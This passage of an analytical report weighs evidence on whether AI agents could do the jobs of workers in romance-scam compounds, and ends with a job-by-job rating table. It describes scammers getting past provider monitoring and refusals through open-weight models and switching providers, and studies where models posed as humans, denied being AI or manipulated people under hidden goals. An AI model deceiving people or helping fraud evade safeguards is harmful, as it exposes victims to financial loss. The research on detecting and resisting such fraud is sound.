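A scammer who builds an agent has no reason to install a filter that might block it. Providers' monitoring of their customers is a more realistic obstacle, but Gressel and colleagues did not test it. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. An account that translates affectionate messages to 40 people under one invented name is suspicious even if each message is harmless. The bans show that such monitoring sometimes works, but nobody outside the companies knows how often it fails.

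The chats were also synthetic. GPT-4.1 wrote them and helped check them, and they stopped before the Sinker. Real scammers make mistakes and bring up investments early, so real chats may be easier to detect. The models and filters tested are also old by now. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in August 2025, and repeating both tests on current models would show whether the companies acted on them.

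Researchers in 2026 have mostly built new detectors instead. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes one that follows a whole conversation. Its test set of 278 conversations is mostly real, but only 17 are romance baiting, with a median length of 17 turns. Even if the system caught all 17, its true detection rate could be as low as 84%. The conversations come from public sources such as scam-reporting communities and forums where people bait scammers, so somebody had already recognised each one as a scam. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether a system can predict how a scam will develop from the early part of the conversation.

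*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) used GPT-4o to assign messages from the app LINE to the stages of a romance scam. Without any context, GPT-4o correctly placed 13 of 14 examples from the stage where a scam continues after the first payment. That fits the results for Llama Guard, since a scam becomes easier to recognise once money is involved, but by this stage the victim has already paid.

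### Scammers talking to a decoy

Collecting a better set of real conversations would require someone to play the victim for weeks. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for this. Its system, Chatterbox, ran social media accounts for 37 invented Americans on Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for strangers to write. People approved the early replies and any sensitive step, such as sending a generated selfie. Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the researchers engaged 568 of them.

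Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over almost eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. In 63% of these conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app, most often WhatsApp, usually within the first few dozen messages. Payment details came much later, if at all. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9% of conversations, after a median of 74 messages. A classifier for persuasion tactics found friendliness and affinity in 96% of conversations and urgency or scarcity in 7%, so the pressure that makes tax scams recognizable was rare in these real chats too.

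The study did not measure how many of the scammers used AI. One of them sent the decoy a request to improve a sentence about sincere communication, apparently meant for a chatbot. The copy-and-paste routine would produce this kind of slip, but a careful operator would leave no such trace. The scammers were also not a sample of compound workers. Some used a codeword by which Nigerian scammers recognise one another, and others wrote in Chinese.

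Scammers also tested the decoys, often by asking whether they were real people, and requested a selfie in 20% of conversations, but many kept talking anyway. The language model cost about $2 a day at the busiest point, although the people checking its work cost more. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to invent the decoys' life stories, but their replies came from DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic could not monitor the chats of a scammer who generated replies this way.

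### Use that no provider detects

The published cases cover only the users companies caught. A worker who tells ChatGPT that they are a scammer is easier to catch than one who asks for a neutral translation, so careless networks are probably over-represented. Some of those caught came back. In a case unrelated to fraud, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that resold access to AI models, and the operator was back within days. The platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Scam companies already have software that can switch between many models, so a refusal by one provider may not stop them.

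A syndicate that uses open-weight models may have no provider that can ban it. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it. A syndicate could run an agent for the Line in the same way. The bosses fear surveillance through Chinese models, but that need not stop them, because a model running on their own computers doesn't send its conversations to anyone.

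Automated fraud might be easier to notice on a commercial service, where thousands of similar conversations would come from one customer. OpenAI did find the API customer behind Date Bait, so the shortage of similar cases is some evidence that such operations were rare on its models. That evidence doesn't cover models that syndicates run themselves. Meta could in principle detect agents running on those models, since any agent needs an account to send messages from. But within days, scammers usually try to move their victims to encrypted apps, where Meta cannot read their messages.

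## Experiments comparing AI agents with human scammers

Providers' records show that scammers use AI, but not whether an AI agent does an operator's job as well as the operator does. Testing that requires a controlled comparison, in which people talk to an AI and to a human under similar conditions. Gressel and colleagues ran the trial closest to a compound's work, a week-long imitation of the Line, alongside their interviews. Other researchers have tested shorter tasks, such as writing phishing emails, making scam calls, recommending investments and collecting debts.

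### A week with two strangers

The team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and related networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study. Ten of those 32 withdrew, and the team analysed the 22 who finished, 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They received a small payment, and most had a university degree.

The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners of the opposite sex for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The conversations were platonic and text-only. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, which participants believed was a person.

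The agent posed as either a freelance software developer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. It kept notes on earlier conversations, answered with human-like delays and followed a daily agenda that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks. The topics moved from food and hobbies to family and feelings, and on the fourth day the agent pretended to be ill to win sympathy. The human partners worked from similar personas and the same general plan. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models.

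On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. This request stood in for the point when a scammer steers a victim towards a fake trading platform. Ten of the 22 participants installed the app the agent recommended, and four installed the one the human recommended.

Participants also rated their trust in each partner before they learned that one was an AI. The agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in 1,000. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, or whether participants felt they could confide in the partner (p = 0.004). The agent also scored higher on felt connection (p = 0.020). Its leads on reliability, or whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and on a scale of trust in online conversations (p = 0.085) were not statistically significant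 at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Participants trusted the agent more than the human overall, by about 0.64 standard deviations. (The paper labels this number r, but it matches a different measure, Cohen's d.) If individual differences in trust followed a bell curve, about three in four participants trusted the agent more. The agent's advantage was larger in warmth than in dependability. Warmth is most of an operator's job, but a victim who is about to hand over savings also has to believe the other person is dependable.

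Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but by those percentages it is 2.3 to 4 times as many. One participant called the agent's company "almost addictive".

A few participants had doubts. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its replies, but believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants accepted its apology for being forgetful.

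When the researchers then revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as obvious once the outcome is known. But participants were told only that one of the two was an AI, not which. Random guessing would produce at least 20 correct answers about once in 16,500 tries, so most participants had noticed something different about the agent without acting on it. A warning might therefore help some scam targets, though their task would be harder because, unlike the participants, they usually have no second partner for comparison and can't be certain that an AI is involved.

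### Ten installs against four

The paper calls the agent's install rate "significantly higher" but names no statistical test for it. The same 22 people received both requests, so the test should use the people who installed just one of the two apps. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many did. Ten people installed the app the agent requested and four installed the one the human requested, so between zero and four people installed both.

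| Installed both apps | Only the agent's | Only the human's | Neither | Chance of so large a gap if both partners were equally persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 15% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 18% |

The last column comes from McNemar's exact test, which treats each person who installed only one app as a fair coin toss. In the first row, all six of these people installed the agent's app. Six fair coin tosses come up all heads or all tails about 3% of the time.

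Only the first row passes the usual 5% threshold, and it applies only if everyone who said yes to the human also said yes to the agent. This is plausible because people who install apps for a partner they like less will probably do so for one they like more. But a single exception would raise the p-value above 5%. The sample is also too small to estimate either rate precisely. The 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 68% for the agent and 5% to 40% for the human. The trust scores are therefore better evidence than the installs, although the installs are quoted more often.

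### Which way the flaws push the result

The human partners were much weaker than real scammers. They chatted as part of their normal duties, while an operator in a compound has weeks of training, often months of practice, and a manager who punishes failure. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a syndicate's workers would probably do better, which would narrow the agent's lead. But operators also perform below their best when they are fifteen hours into a shift with dozens of chats open.

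The trial also leaves out operators who copy and paste ChatGPT's replies, a practice insiders described. Such an operator might seem as warm as the agent, because a similar model would be writing her messages. Replacing her with an agent would then save labour without winning more trust.

Participants dealt with both partners at once, which probably exaggerated the gap. A polite university employee may seem dull next to a partner who asks about your day and always seems interested in the answer, but scam victims seldom have that comparison. The paper also doesn't report how many employees shared the 22 participants. If there were only three or four, the result partly reflects their personalities.

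A more serious problem is that the two partners recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, which some people may prefer. The agent had mentioned helping a friend improve its app on the fifth day, so its request two days later sounded like a small favour. The human used a different pretext, which the paper doesn't describe. The difference between the apps and pretexts could have helped either partner, and it is large enough to explain the whole gap in installs. The researchers could have removed the problem by having the partners swap apps for half of the participants.

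Other features of the study probably raised compliance with both partners. According to a longer version of the appendix, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. On the seventh day the agent also mentioned that the study was about to end. A participant could easily have taken the request as one more task, or assumed that the university had checked the app. But the instructions barred participants from sending or requesting links, and according to the longer appendix, the agent's request came with a shortened link. That may have put a few people off.

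Participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether an agent can keep strangers talking without such an agreement. Most real targets drop out early. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left despite being offered payment, citing lack of time or interest. If all ten had refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been 31% for the agent and 13% for the human.

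Participants also had very little at stake, since they could delete the app in seconds. The 46% figure is better read as the share of people who would take the first step towards the fake platform, and the researchers warn that it does not predict how many would lose money.

The effect of the short duration is harder to judge. Over two months an agent has more chances to contradict itself, but the victim grows more attached and may forgive more mistakes. The AI decoys in *Victim as a Service* kept scammers talking for up to 46 days, which suggests a model can sustain an identity for longer than a week. However, those scammers had a financial reason to overlook mistakes, and human reviewers approved the decoys' early replies.

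The trial also probably understated what a current agent could do, because its participants were well educated and, the researchers argue, harder to fool than typical targets, and, more importantly, because it used models from early 2025. Even so, the finding it best supports is modest. An AI agent passed as a human friend for a week, and people who had promised to keep chatting liked it better than a human novice. Whether it would beat an experienced operator remains untested.

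### First contact by email and phone

Phishing emails are a rough substitute for the Hook, since both need a stranger to respond once to an unexpected message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 participants. Emails that an AI system produced entirely by itself got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same rate as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for control emails.

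If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people. With groups that small, two methods can produce the same click rate even when one is really 25 percentage points better. The experts also wrote emails to suit a range of research interests, because tailoring each one would have taken much longer. The trial therefore shows that AI could match an expert's semi-personalised email at much lower cost. Scripted greetings sent to hundreds of people a day are no harder to match, so the result probably applies to the operators who send them.

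*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports a test on 108 senior volunteers from two organisations in California. The researchers got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails and sent each volunteer between one and three. Some volunteers clicked, but the study included no emails written by human scammers, so it can't show whether older people are more likely to fall for the AI-written ones.

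Scam compounds also use phone calls for a different kind of work, such as impersonating the police or a bank. The largest comparison, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, covered 4,100 American adults. Each heard one recording, or read one transcript, from five scam scenarios, then said whether they would comply. The recordings used either a human voice or one of six AI voice models. Overall, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure". The highest rate, 36.1%, was for a cloned voice posing as a sister in trouble. The rate was 32.6% for a human voice asking for a donation and 24.1% for a human voice in a scam about a grandmother and the police.

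The title claims more than this design can support. The study compared recorded voices, and no scammer spoke to anybody. Participants had no money at risk. They also could not argue back, so the study didn't test whether a caller can handle an objection. Counting "unsure" as compliance also raises every rate, for human and AI voices alike. The fair conclusion is that a good synthetic voice no longer gives a scam away. Participants correctly labelled AI voices 70.3% of the time but recognised real humans only 24% to 46% of the time, so they seem to have suspected most of the voices of being machines.

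The study also estimates that a scam using a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using any of three AI models would make between $1 and $3. But compounds pay far less: even the highest base wage that Amerhauser and Thill recorded, $700 a month, comes to about $1.50 an hour over thirty 16-hour days. AI calling could therefore make financial sense for scammers in the United States long before it replaced callers in the compounds.

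Some experiments have used live conversation. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that combined a language model, a synthetic voice and a phone line. In controlled experiments, it extracted sensitive information from people "at substantial rates". Extracting a password in one call is a much shorter job than the Line, but the experiments show that an agent can keep a phone conversation going without relying on a recording.

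### Steering people towards an investment

Late in the Line, an operator starts to bring up investing. The large experiment closest to this stage is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read cards arguing one side. The finance task was to divide an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. The health task was to choose between two invented supplements, and the public policy task was to consider a proposal such as reforming farm subsidies.

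The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other they instead told it not to deceive. They then measured participants' opinions and offered each participant two chances to act, one of which cost part of a bonus payment. The table compares the chats with the cards.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
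|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion grew stronger | More often with AI | More often with AI | Less often with AI that had no instruction to manipulate |
| Opinion switched sides | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often, but only with AI told to manipulate |
| Agreed to a free step, such as seeing an adviser | No clear difference | More often with AI | No clear difference |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | More often with AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |

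The AI therefore got people to risk money in only one of three subjects, though it was the one that matters most for romance baiting. Participants thought they were staking a $1 bonus, but nobody actually invested it. They also knew they were using an AI platform, whereas a victim of romance baiting thinks the advice comes from a friend who has already made money this way, which should be far more persuasive.

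This experiment had no human persuader either. A conversation with AI beat a few cards, but a human operator might have beaten them as well. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. The cards were also unusually effective in health, which could explain part of the weak result there. For a direct comparison with people, Akbulut's team cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI models persuaded better than humans with a financial incentive to succeed, and better than political consultants. Hackenburg's team found that the amount of factual information in a message mattered most, and that tailoring it to the individual helped only a little. An operator asking about someone's lunch relies on neither facts nor arguments, so those results apply more to the investment pitch than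 to the friendship before it.

In the policy chats, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions changed about as many minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. If the same is true of scams, an AI agent has little need for the threats and urgency that make a tax scam easy for a filter to flag.

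### Getting reluctant people to pay

A closer has to persuade someone to send real money, often despite that person's doubts. Researchers can study something similar in debt collection, which is legal and involves people's own money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used data from a Chinese consumer lender that had both human and AI callers. The average overdue amount was small, about $160. AI made the calls on a randomly chosen group of overdue loans for the first four days before people took over, while people made all the calls on a comparison group.

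After those four days, AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had. Human callers then closed most of the gap, which fell to 2 points five days later and 0.8 points by the thirtieth day after the due date. A small gap remained a year later, and borrowers whom AI had called first were 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each later payment.

After a first conversation with AI, 21 percentage points fewer borrowers promised to pay than after one with a human, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. For very small debts, which the company mostly left to AI permanently, AI's shortfall lasted longest among borrowers with poor credit. Choi and colleagues think that reliable borrowers mainly need a reminder, while the others need persuading. Scam companies might similarly use software for victims who are eager to invest but still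 need people for those who hesitate.

However, these AI callers are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. The data cover 2021 to 2023, and the callers spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted every reply into one of seven categories and followed a script. Choi and colleagues also suspect that people mind less about breaking a promise to a machine, a disadvantage that a scam agent might avoid by posing as a human. In an earlier trial they cite, by Luo and colleagues (2019), AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled human callers did, but their success rate was 80% lower when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI.

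Two randomised trials with a loan-collection firm, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, had the opposite result. AI agents that did not disclose that they were AI expressed the required emotions more accurately than employees did. They collected 49% to 94% more than the employees when the emotion suited the situation, but their greater accuracy did not reliably bring in more money when the emotion was unsuitable. Knowing when to be stern and when to be kind is a large part of a closer's skill, so these trials are the best evidence that AI could eventually do the job.

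An AI agent did less well on sales calls. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) scored one against human sales staff on 22 criteria in blind tests. The AI came close to the staff in the routine parts of a call but was worse at persuading customers and answering their objections. Insiders gave Gressel and colleagues much the same reason for keeping people on the Sinker. The sales agent's model is more than a year old, though, and its developers were still adjusting its instructions when they published.

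### No one has tested a closer

None of these trials put an AI agent in a closer's position. No ethics committee would approve a study that defrauds people, and debt collection differs from fraud because the borrower owes the money. Researchers have therefore replaced the victim with software. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses MakeMePay, a test in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get another model to pay, 100 times for each pairing. The test is cheap and harms nobody, and it can show which model pushes hardest for payment. But a simulated target has no savings to lose and no relatives to warn it, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a person would react.

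AI outperformed people in several of the experiments, yet syndicates leave the closing to senior staff. These two kinds of evidence mostly address different questions. The experiments measured whether AI can win a small concession from someone who risks almost nothing. Insiders described whom a syndicate trusts with a victim worth $100,000, given the models of 2025 and the cost of a mistake, and none of them reported a trial in which AI did the closing and failed. Both kinds of evidence could be right if AI closes well on average but occasionally makes a mistake that loses a rich victim.

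Researchers could test something closer to the real job without defrauding anyone. They could give participants a few hundred dollars to keep, then compare how much of it an AI agent and an experienced salesperson could persuade them to stake. People are usually more careless with money they received that morning than with their savings, so the rates would still overstate how well either would do in a real scam. But the difference between the AI and the human would be more informative than any existing result.

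The handover from operator to closer could be tested in the same way, and it matters more for operators' jobs. In the week-long study, the agent that built the friendship also made the request. In a compound, the closer takes over the account and has to imitate the operator's writing style. If AI agents replaced operators but people still did the closing, a person would have to take over a relationship the agent had built over two months without the victim noticing. Operators already pass victims to closers successfully, which is some reason to expect this to work. The change in style might be greater between an agent and a hurried manager than between two people, unless the closer also uses a model to write the messages.

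## Which compound jobs AI agents could do in late 2026

The seven-day trial used models from early 2025, so it can't show what an agent could do in a compound now. The evidence from 2026 is better, but hardly any of it concerns fraud. Researchers have timed agents on software projects, had them sell sofas and hotel rooms, and tested how they handle phone calls and live video. Each of these tasks resembles at least one job on the task map.

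Whether agents do these jobs also depends on what their providers allow and whom the bosses prefer to use. Any current image model could draw a forged bank letter, for example, but its provider may block the request. Even if an agent were able and willing to take $100,000 from a victim, the boss might prefer a closer who has done it before.

### Software and long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

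Building the fake trading platform is the compound job closest to these tasks. The site must show prices, balances and invented profits but doesn't have to execute trades, so it is much simpler than the exchange it imitates. If a developer needed three eight-hour days to build one, the work would fall within the horizon. Vendors on the guarantee marketplaces already sell fake investment apps, so an agent would mostly replace vendors' programmers rather than workers inside the compound.

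These time horizon estimates are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be 12 hours or 62. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Research at an AI company is messy, though, while building a fake trading site is more like a benchmark task because there is a clear test of whether the page shows the invented profit.

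Time horizons are a poor guide to the Line. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Two months of affectionate messages are similar, because each reply takes a minute or two and an agent needs only a good record of the earlier chat to connect them. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and can't be scored automatically.

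Models do worse on work of that kind. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Hong (2026) tried six models on office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

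A compound expects much less of an operator, who starts after a short course and works from a script. Fraud also provides some of the feedback that office work lacks. A company that sends thousands of greetings a day soon learns which ones get answers. But it waits weeks to learn whether a style of friendship leads to a deposit, and it may see only a few large closings in a month. So scripts for the Hook are the easiest for a manager or a model to improve by trial and error.

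### Selling by chat

Lawful online sales staff do a job similar to an operator's, and one large trial compares them with an AI. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 live websites from May to September 2026, randomly assigning each visitor to a version of the site. Javo could search the catalogue, check availability and start a booking. Twenty of the sites also had their own chat staff, 59 people in total, with a median of 25 months in the job.

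On those 20 sites, 11.26% of the visitors who wrote to Javo went on to buy, book or leave a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to a person. Customers rated the two almost identically. A chat with Javo cost $0.06 and a chat with a person $3.40, or about 53 cents and $30 for each success. (Compound operators cost far less than these staff, so the saving there would be smaller.)

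Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. The trial was designed with a 10% margin for calling the agent no worse than people, but the results use 7%. Visitors could see which kind of chat they were getting, so those who chose to write to a machine may have differed from those who chose a person. I would not rely on the results to the second decimal place, but the trial is large, and it would probably have shown if the agent did much worse than people.

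Javo's conduct is better evidence about compound jobs than its sales are. It asked about a customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of chats, compared with 81% for staff. An operator filtering targets asks similar questions for a different purpose. Javo eased a customer's objection in 60% of chats, compared with 57% for staff. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, did so in only 39% with the same tools, and Javo's sales rate was 21.6% higher than that model's. Models have improved since GPT-5.2, but training on sales conversations evidently mattered.

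The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, and the customers had come to shop, so the trial doesn't show whether an AI agent could keep a stranger's affection for two months. On the other hand, Javo told every visitor it was an AI. A scammer's agent would hide this, and hiding it made a large difference in the older loan-renewal experiment.

### Phone calls and live video

Agents are weaker on the phone than in text. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a text model completed 85% of 278 customer-service tasks, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise and varied accents. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) later tested five commercial voice systems with simulated callers in banking, insurance, travel and other settings, and the best system completed 49% of the tasks. Over a telephone line, the systems misheard about one in six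 spoken credentials.

The second-best system, GPT-Realtime-2.1, passed 43% of single attempts. If its failures were random, it would pass all three attempts at the same task about 8% of the time, but it did so 21% of the time. It therefore handled some tasks dependably but rarely completed others, and a company that knew which tasks it handled dependably could give it only those. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists newer systems, including Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0.

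These tests are harder than some phone scams, because a bank's agent must find the right record and apply the right rule, while someone posing as a police officer mainly has to sound convincing and keep the other person talking. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, one of the five systems, took turns in conversation fairly well but completed only about 1% of its tasks. It might therefore be quite useful to a fraudster even though a bank could not use it. However, the simulated callers were more patient than real people, and a frightened victim may interrupt, cry or hand the phone to a relative.

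On video, an agent also has to react to what it sees. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao et al., 2026) tested nine interactive avatars on 216 short clips of people talking and scored their replies from −3 to +3. Every avatar scored between 1.01 and 2.03 for the general quality of its replies, but below zero, on average, for responding to the speaker's facial expression, gaze, head movements and gestures. When one speaker said "I'm dead" while describing the distress of quitting a job, an avatar asked whether this was a joke. An AI judge assigned the scores, so they are approximate, but all nine avatars showed the same weakness.

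That weakness hardly matters in a short verification call, but it would if a doubtful victim started to cry, or held something up to the camera and waited for a reaction. Cost and equipment are smaller obstacles, since *Vidu S1* (2026) reports speed tests of a real-time avatar on consumer graphics cards.

Recorded clips and photographs are easier to fake. *Avatar V* (2026) reports a small test by the system's makers in which three annotators saw a generated clip beside a real one and picked the real one in 42 of 54 judgments. A scam victim has no real clip for comparison. Viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recognised 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos, and were equally confident about both. People do worse with still pictures. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces, many of which found that untrained people performed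 close to chance. Software can therefore do nearly all the work of an operator's materials team, at least for pictures.

Detection software may not expose a live fake either. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), a program that tracks where the person on a call is looking identified real-time deepfakes with 82.5% accuracy. If one call in 1,000 were fake and the program were equally accurate on real and fake calls, it would wrongly flag about 175 real calls for every fake call made, too many for a platform to block flagged calls automatically.

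All the same, a compound has a good alternative to a live avatar. A hired "AI model" with face-swapping software can react to tears.

### What lawful contact centres found

Ordinary companies also want to replace people who type replies all day, and their results are easier to see than a syndicate's. Many began by using AI to assist these workers. *AI and jobs* (2025) covers a field study in which a chatbot's suggestions raised support workers' productivity by 15%, and by up to 30% for the less experienced. Others let AI agents answer some customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes a 2024 Alibaba trial with 647 customer-service workers, in which some supervised an agent that answered suitable chats while they handled the rest themselves. Alibaba extended the system to all its customer-service workers the day after the trial ended.

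Some companies later changed their minds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a bot, then reversed the decision within weeks because calls had increased, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The payments company Klarna hired freelance agents after its chief executive told Bloomberg that a focus on cost had produced "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna still described itself as AI-first and was not replacing most employees who left.

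Surveys suggest it is not rare for employers to cut jobs because of AI and then rehire. eMarketer's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* reports that 32% of US hiring managers had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for the same or a similar one. The Washington Times (2026) reports an employer survey in which 35.6% had rehired more than half of the people they let go because of AI. Neither figure shows how many jobs were lost permanently. Gartner (2026), a research firm, found in April that 31% of customer-service leaders had made or planned frontline layoffs driven by AI, and that 63% were shrinking their teams by not replacing people who left. In February, it had predicted that half of the companies blaming AI for job cuts would rehire by 2027, but it also judged that the wider economy explained most recent cuts better than automation did.

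A company that rehires workers it had replaced with AI may have found that AI can do the job, but worse than its customers will tolerate. Fraudsters have a different tolerance for poor work.

Some chatbot failures that embarrass a lawful company would not hurt a syndicate. Air Canada was legally responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger, and the support bot of the software company Cursor made up policies, according to CMSWire. Victims can't sue a syndicate for its chatbot's mistakes, and its human operators already make things up as part of the job. A rise in incoming messages defeated the Australian bank's plan, but a syndicate wants people to keep writing. It also contacts thousands of targets, so it loses little when one gets bored and stops replying.

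Other failures would do more harm to a compound than to a bank. A bank customer who realises that the agent is a bot is annoyed, but a romance-baiting victim who realises it learns that the whole relationship is false. The victim would learn the same from an agent that invents a sister in March and forgets her in April. Operators make such mistakes too, but 261 people each make different ones. If one agent held all the conversations and a newspaper published a phrase it tended to repeat, every current victim could check their messages for it on the same day.

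### What a commercial model would agree to

AI models are most likely to refuse when the fraud is visible in the request. Friendly chat looks innocent, as the filter tests showed. A forged passport, or a notice that a withdrawal is frozen until the victim pays a fee, is easier to recognize as fraud. But OpenAI found networks using ChatGPT for closers' messages and forged documents too, so providers can't count on refusals even for these requests.

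Account bans are a more serious problem for an automated syndicate than for one with human operators. If OpenAI bans an operator's account, she can open another and continue, because she remembers the victim or has the chat in front of her. If a syndicate's agents all depend on one provider, a ban could cut off contact with hundreds of victims in an afternoon, after two months of building those friendships. The shutdown of the 007TG suite in December 2025 caused a similar disruption, although its customers still had workers who could keep messaging.

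A syndicate can avoid that risk without losing much quality by using open-weight models. Javo, which matched human sales staff, was built from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that is fairly small by current standards. Four of the nine avatars that Pan and colleagues tested were also open source, and open-weight voice models exist. Commercial safeguards therefore make automation less convenient and somewhat more expensive, but not impossible.

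### Ratings for each job

Benchmarks barely measure the jobs that involve moving people, cash or bank accounts. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, Stephanie Baroud of Interpol says AI can produce a realistic job advertisement within seconds, without the mistakes that used to give fake ones away. Her colleague Neal Jetton expects scam operators to still need recruiters, coordinators, money handlers and a few engineers. Of these, METR's evidence casts the most doubt on the need for engineers.

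In the table, "within reach" means that a current agent could probably meet the standard that compounds accept from people they have trained for a few weeks, whether or not a syndicate has tried it. Translation has its own row because it is the one task that AI has largely taken over.

| Job | Rating | Main evidence | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, within the operator's job | Already done largely by AI | Insiders and scam software | Slang and tone |
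| First contact | Within reach of current agents | Bulk software sends openings; a chatbot took first replies at Date Bait | Platforms remove accounts |
| Filtering | Within reach of current agents | Javo questioned customers as often as staff did (Tannenbaum) | People lie about money, and errors surface late |
| Scripting | Within reach of current agents | Banned networks wrote life stories with ChatGPT | Judging what will work over weeks |
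| Trust building | Within reach of current agents | Seven-day trial; lawful sales chats | Two months without a serious contradiction |
| Live video | Technically possible but held back by trust or identity | Nine avatars spoke well and missed visual cues (Pan and colleagues) | One odd reaction can expose the fraud |
| Closing | Technically possible but held back by trust or identity | Javo matched staff on ordinary purchases (Tannenbaum) | A boss's fear of losing a rich victim |
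| Building fake platforms | Within reach of current agents | 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks (Kinniment and colleagues) | Refusals; sites get taken down |
| Supervision | Within reach of current agents | Monitoring software; the Alibaba trial shows people supervising agents | Somebody must handle the exceptions |
| Laundering | Technically possible but held back by trust or identity | Software already routes the transfers | Legal names, reputation and cash |
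| Recruitment: advertisements and interviews | Within reach of current agents | Interpol's account (The Star) | Applicants who ask for proof |
| Recruitment: moving people | Needs people on the spot | Survivors' accounts of brokers and border crossings | Drivers, guides and bribes |
| Guarding | Needs people on the spot | Survivors' accounts | Physical force |

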